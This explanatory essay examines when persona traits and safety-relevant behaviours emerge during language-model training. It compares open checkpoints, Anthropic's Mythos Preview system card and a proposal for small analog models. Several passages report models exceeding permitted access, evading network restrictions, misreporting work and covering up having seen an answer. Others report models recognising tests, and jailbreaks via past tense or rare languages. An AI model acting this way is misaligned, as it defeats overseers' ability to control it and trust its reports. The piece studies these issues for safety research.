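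The prompt format also matters. The researchers extracted evil vectors from dialogues and short stories as well as character descriptions. All three kinds of vector worked, but the similarity between any two was below 0.5. About 72% of the outputs prompted with character descriptions passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. A study that relied on dialogues might have concluded that the evil vector emerged later in training only because it had too few usable examples.

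### How far the two runs agree

The researchers repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, which has a different tokenizer, data mixture and training recipe.

| | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints tested | 17 | 15 |
| Spacing of released checkpoints | About 4 billion tokens | About 210 billion tokens |
| First usable vectors | About 13 billion tokens | 210 billion tokens, the first checkpoint |
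| Steering towards humour | Barely works by the end | Works better |
| Early evil vectors applied to the finished assistant | Effective | Almost no effect if taken before 13 trillion tokens |
| Sadism in the model's portrayals of evil | Grows during training | Grows during training |
| Indirectness in its portrayals of sycophancy | Declines | No similar decline |

Both models had usable persona vectors by 210 billion tokens. The comparison can't show whether the traits appeared in the same order, because any changes like those early in OLMo 3's training would have happened before the first Apertus checkpoint. The results could look the same even if Apertus had acquired the four traits in the reverse order.

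The disagreement about evil matters more for safety. If an early vector can steer the finished model, a developer could use it to look for the trait during training. In Apertus, this would have failed for evil until most of the run was over, although early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly remained useful. The researchers steered the Apertus assistant less strongly toward evil (c = 0.3) than toward the other two traits (0.5 and 0.7), so stronger steering might have revealed an effect from the early evil vectors.

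OLMo 3's post-training had three stages. The first, training on example answers, weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell only in the second stage, when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these directions and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. However, the order of those adjustments follows the developers' training schedule, so other models shouldn't be expected to share it.

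The study compares two models of nearly the same size, so it can't show whether size changes the order. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, both used at most 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation run. OLMo 3 32B and Apertus-70B also have public checkpoints, and repeating the test on them would be an obvious next step.

### Unfinished versions of a frontier model

Frontier developers describe their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes several kinds of evidence from before the model was finished. Anthropic first made an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour review by a small group.

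The review consisted of about a dozen quick assessments of one checkpoint. The checkpoint refused to help steal model weights, but it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic explains that its automated tests did not imitate long working sessions well, and that testers need many transcripts to catch rare behaviour.

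A second source is reinforcement learning. Anthropic used an earlier Claude model to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model being trained tried to get around network restrictions to download something that would make its task easier, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it gained more access to its computer than the task allowed, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted interface.

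The card gives one overall rate for each behaviour, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them became more common during training. A breakdown by training stage might not help much for the rarest behaviour. If Anthropic reviewed 300,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.01% would mean 30 successful attempts, or about three in each tenth of the training period. The broader category would have about 60 in each tenth, enough to show a rough trend. But the tasks may also have changed during training, so a rise could come from harder tasks rather than a change in the model.

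Anthropic also compares how early and final versions of a model behave when used by Anthropic's staff. In one case, Anthropic had told an early version not to read certain database records. The model saw the answer by accident, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, none of them from the final version. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents of any kind came from earlier versions.

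These comparisons cover only two broad points, early and final, and the rates are so low that a count of zero can mislead. At a true rate of one in a million, there is a 37% chance of seeing no cases in a million transcripts. The number of incidents also depends on how much staff used each version. More importantly, Anthropic changed the training at several points in response to what it saw. The apparent improvement therefore reflects those changes, and another developer's model wouldn't necessarily improve at the same stage.

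### Before and after post-training

Two analyses in the same card are more like the open study, because they compare the pretrained model with the final one. In the first, Anthropic took transcripts in which a post-trained version had done something unwanted, cut them off just before that point, and had both models continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but deceived people and took destructive actions slightly less often.

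The transcripts were chosen because a post-trained model had misbehaved in them, which makes it easier to find high rates of misbehaviour after post-training. The two decreases are therefore more persuasive than the two increases. Anthropic adds that the opening of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour for the pretrained model to continue, and that it is hard to say how a pretrained model naturally behaves as a coding agent.

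The second analysis used persona vectors. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made an early version of Mythos Preview think more before acting and take fewer destructive actions. When Anthropic gave the pretrained and final models the same text, vectors for such traits were more active in the final model, while most emotion vectors were about equally active in both.

This fits the conclusion that post-training adjusts existing directions, but it can't show when during pretraining they formed. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual internal features often changed during post-training. These features come from a different method and aren't persona vectors, but the finding suggests that some directions in a pretrained model may have a different effect in the finished assistant.

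| Evidence about Mythos Preview | Points in training | What an outsider can learn about order |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour review | One early snapshot | Nothing |
| Review of reinforcement learning | Many, combined into one rate | Nothing |
| Incidents in staff use | Early versions and the final one | Which problems became rarer after repairs |
| Continued transcripts | Pretrained and final | Which behaviours rose or fell |
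| Persona and emotion vectors | Pretrained and final | Which directions became more active |

None of this tests whether evil, sycophancy and impoliteness become steerable before humour in a frontier run. Anthropic measured different traits, mostly after pretraining, and the comparisons have too few points to show when anything changed. Anthropic could probably learn more from material it already has, because it runs its automated behavioural audit regularly during training and periodically checks post-training transcripts for internal signs of deception or cheating.

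Comparing released models is a poor substitute for comparing stages of one training run, because each is a finished model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how often a model's internal state suggests that it has recognized a test and let this shape a choice. The figure is 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Fable 5.2 doesn't add another point, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pair as one underlying model with different safeguards.

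The earlier figures for Mythos Preview can't be added to the series either. Anthropic used a different method and found signs of unspoken test awareness in about 29% of conversations in its main behavioural tests. The figure was 7.6% when it counted individual turns and included cases in which the model mentioned the test aloud.

Test awareness also complicates any future study of how safety-related behaviour develops. If later checkpoints are better at recognizing tests, unwanted behaviour could appear to fade during training when the model has only learned to avoid it when tested. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, a falling rate of misbehaviour across checkpoints would be hard to interpret.

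### Small stand-ins for frontier models

Outsiders could learn more if developers released a small model made with the same recipe as each frontier model. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments require this. An analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters, a similar architecture and the same training data. The developer would finish training the analog by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. It would then publish the analog's weights within one to three months of the frontier model's launch.

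Their case rests on evidence that safety methods transfer from small models to large ones. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), whose lead author also co-wrote the proposal, found a steering vector that suppressed a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When they translated it into the activations of models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it cut the behaviour from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. Lee and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, with similar success.

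In these transfers, the larger model was at most about eight times the size of the smaller one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The proposal also cites evidence that models' internal representations become more alike as they grow. But if that is why methods transfer, the smallest models should be the least reliable stand-ins. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

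Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog of 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or 0.1% of a frontier training budget, which seems too low. By the usual rule, a model with 0.5 to 5% of the parameters needs 0.5 to 5% of the compute if it trains on the same text. Sharing data and infrastructure with the main run, as they suggest, would reduce the preparation work but not the training compute. But a more expensive analog would be more useful. At the 5% limit, the analog of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁴, nearly as many as were used to train Apertus-70B.

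Researchers would learn little from the analogs, as proposed, about the order in which models learn things, because the release requirements don't include intermediate checkpoints. Distillation would also make a finished analog behave like the frontier model partly by imitation, even if the two had developed differently. Releasing checkpoints from the analog's pretraining would fix the first problem and avoid the second. Outsiders could then measure the order in which a model learns from a frontier developer's own data, which they can't do with any open suite. Only the developer could check whether the frontier model learned in the same order.

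### The case for studying training directly

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to explain how training produces a model's behaviour. They are less confident that findings transfer across scales, arguing that without predictive theories, "success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next". They set out three goals, each harder than the last: to predict a property of a model before training finishes, to intervene when a run is heading towards an undesirable result, and to design training that reliably produces the properties developers want.

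Proponents of shaping a model's behaviour during training mainly argue that repairs made afterwards are brittle. Researchers have undone safety training by fine-tuning models on harmless data, and evaded it by putting a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. But progress on shaping behaviour during training is uneven. For example, a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US employment statistics can't get this result just by matching those proportions in the training data, and no known training method achieves it.

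An opposing view is that developers have to reduce harm now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want the study of training to supplement them. The case of Mythos Preview gives some support to both sides. Anthropic apparently removed the worst behaviour through changes during post-training, without a general theory of why it arose, but discovered that behaviour only after staff had started using the model.

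Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed that the directions for harmful traits form early in pretraining, but they did not remove any data or alter a direction during training to see whether the finished model changed. Their results therefore don't establish their claim that pretraining, especially its earliest stages, is the natural place to intervene on these traits. In OLMo 3, the clearest reduction in the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors came from post-training. An experiment on a small model could at least test whether filtering the first 13 billion tokens has a lasting effect, or whether the same directions form later from the remaining text.

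### Reasons to withhold checkpoints

The analog proposal is designed to protect developers' commercial interests. It would let them keep their training infrastructure, optimizers and detailed data secret. The wide range of permitted sizes is meant to conceal how large the frontier model is, and the analog should be too weak to compete with it. Releasing a full set of frontier checkpoints would give less protection in each respect, because competitors could see the model's size and architecture and work out from its progress roughly when the developer changed the data or the learning rate.

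There are also security reasons. Upadhyay and colleagues would require developers to check that an analog can't help anyone extract dangerous capabilities or practise attacks on the larger model's safeguards. Anthropic kept even the finished Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and says that systems handling model weights have significant extra security. Intermediate checkpoints could be riskier than the finished model. Late pretraining checkpoints might have much of the finished model's ability without any safety training, and the versions of Mythos Preview that tried to hide what they had done were early post-trained ones.

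These objections apply much less to releasing test scores than to releasing weights. A developer could run a published set of tests on 20 or 30 checkpoints of a frontier run and release only the scores, leaving out tests of dangerous skills. The scores would still reveal something about the training schedule, and outsiders would have to trust the developer's scores unless an independent evaluator had access to the checkpoints. But the scores would be enough to compare the order in which the frontier model learned things with the order in an open model.
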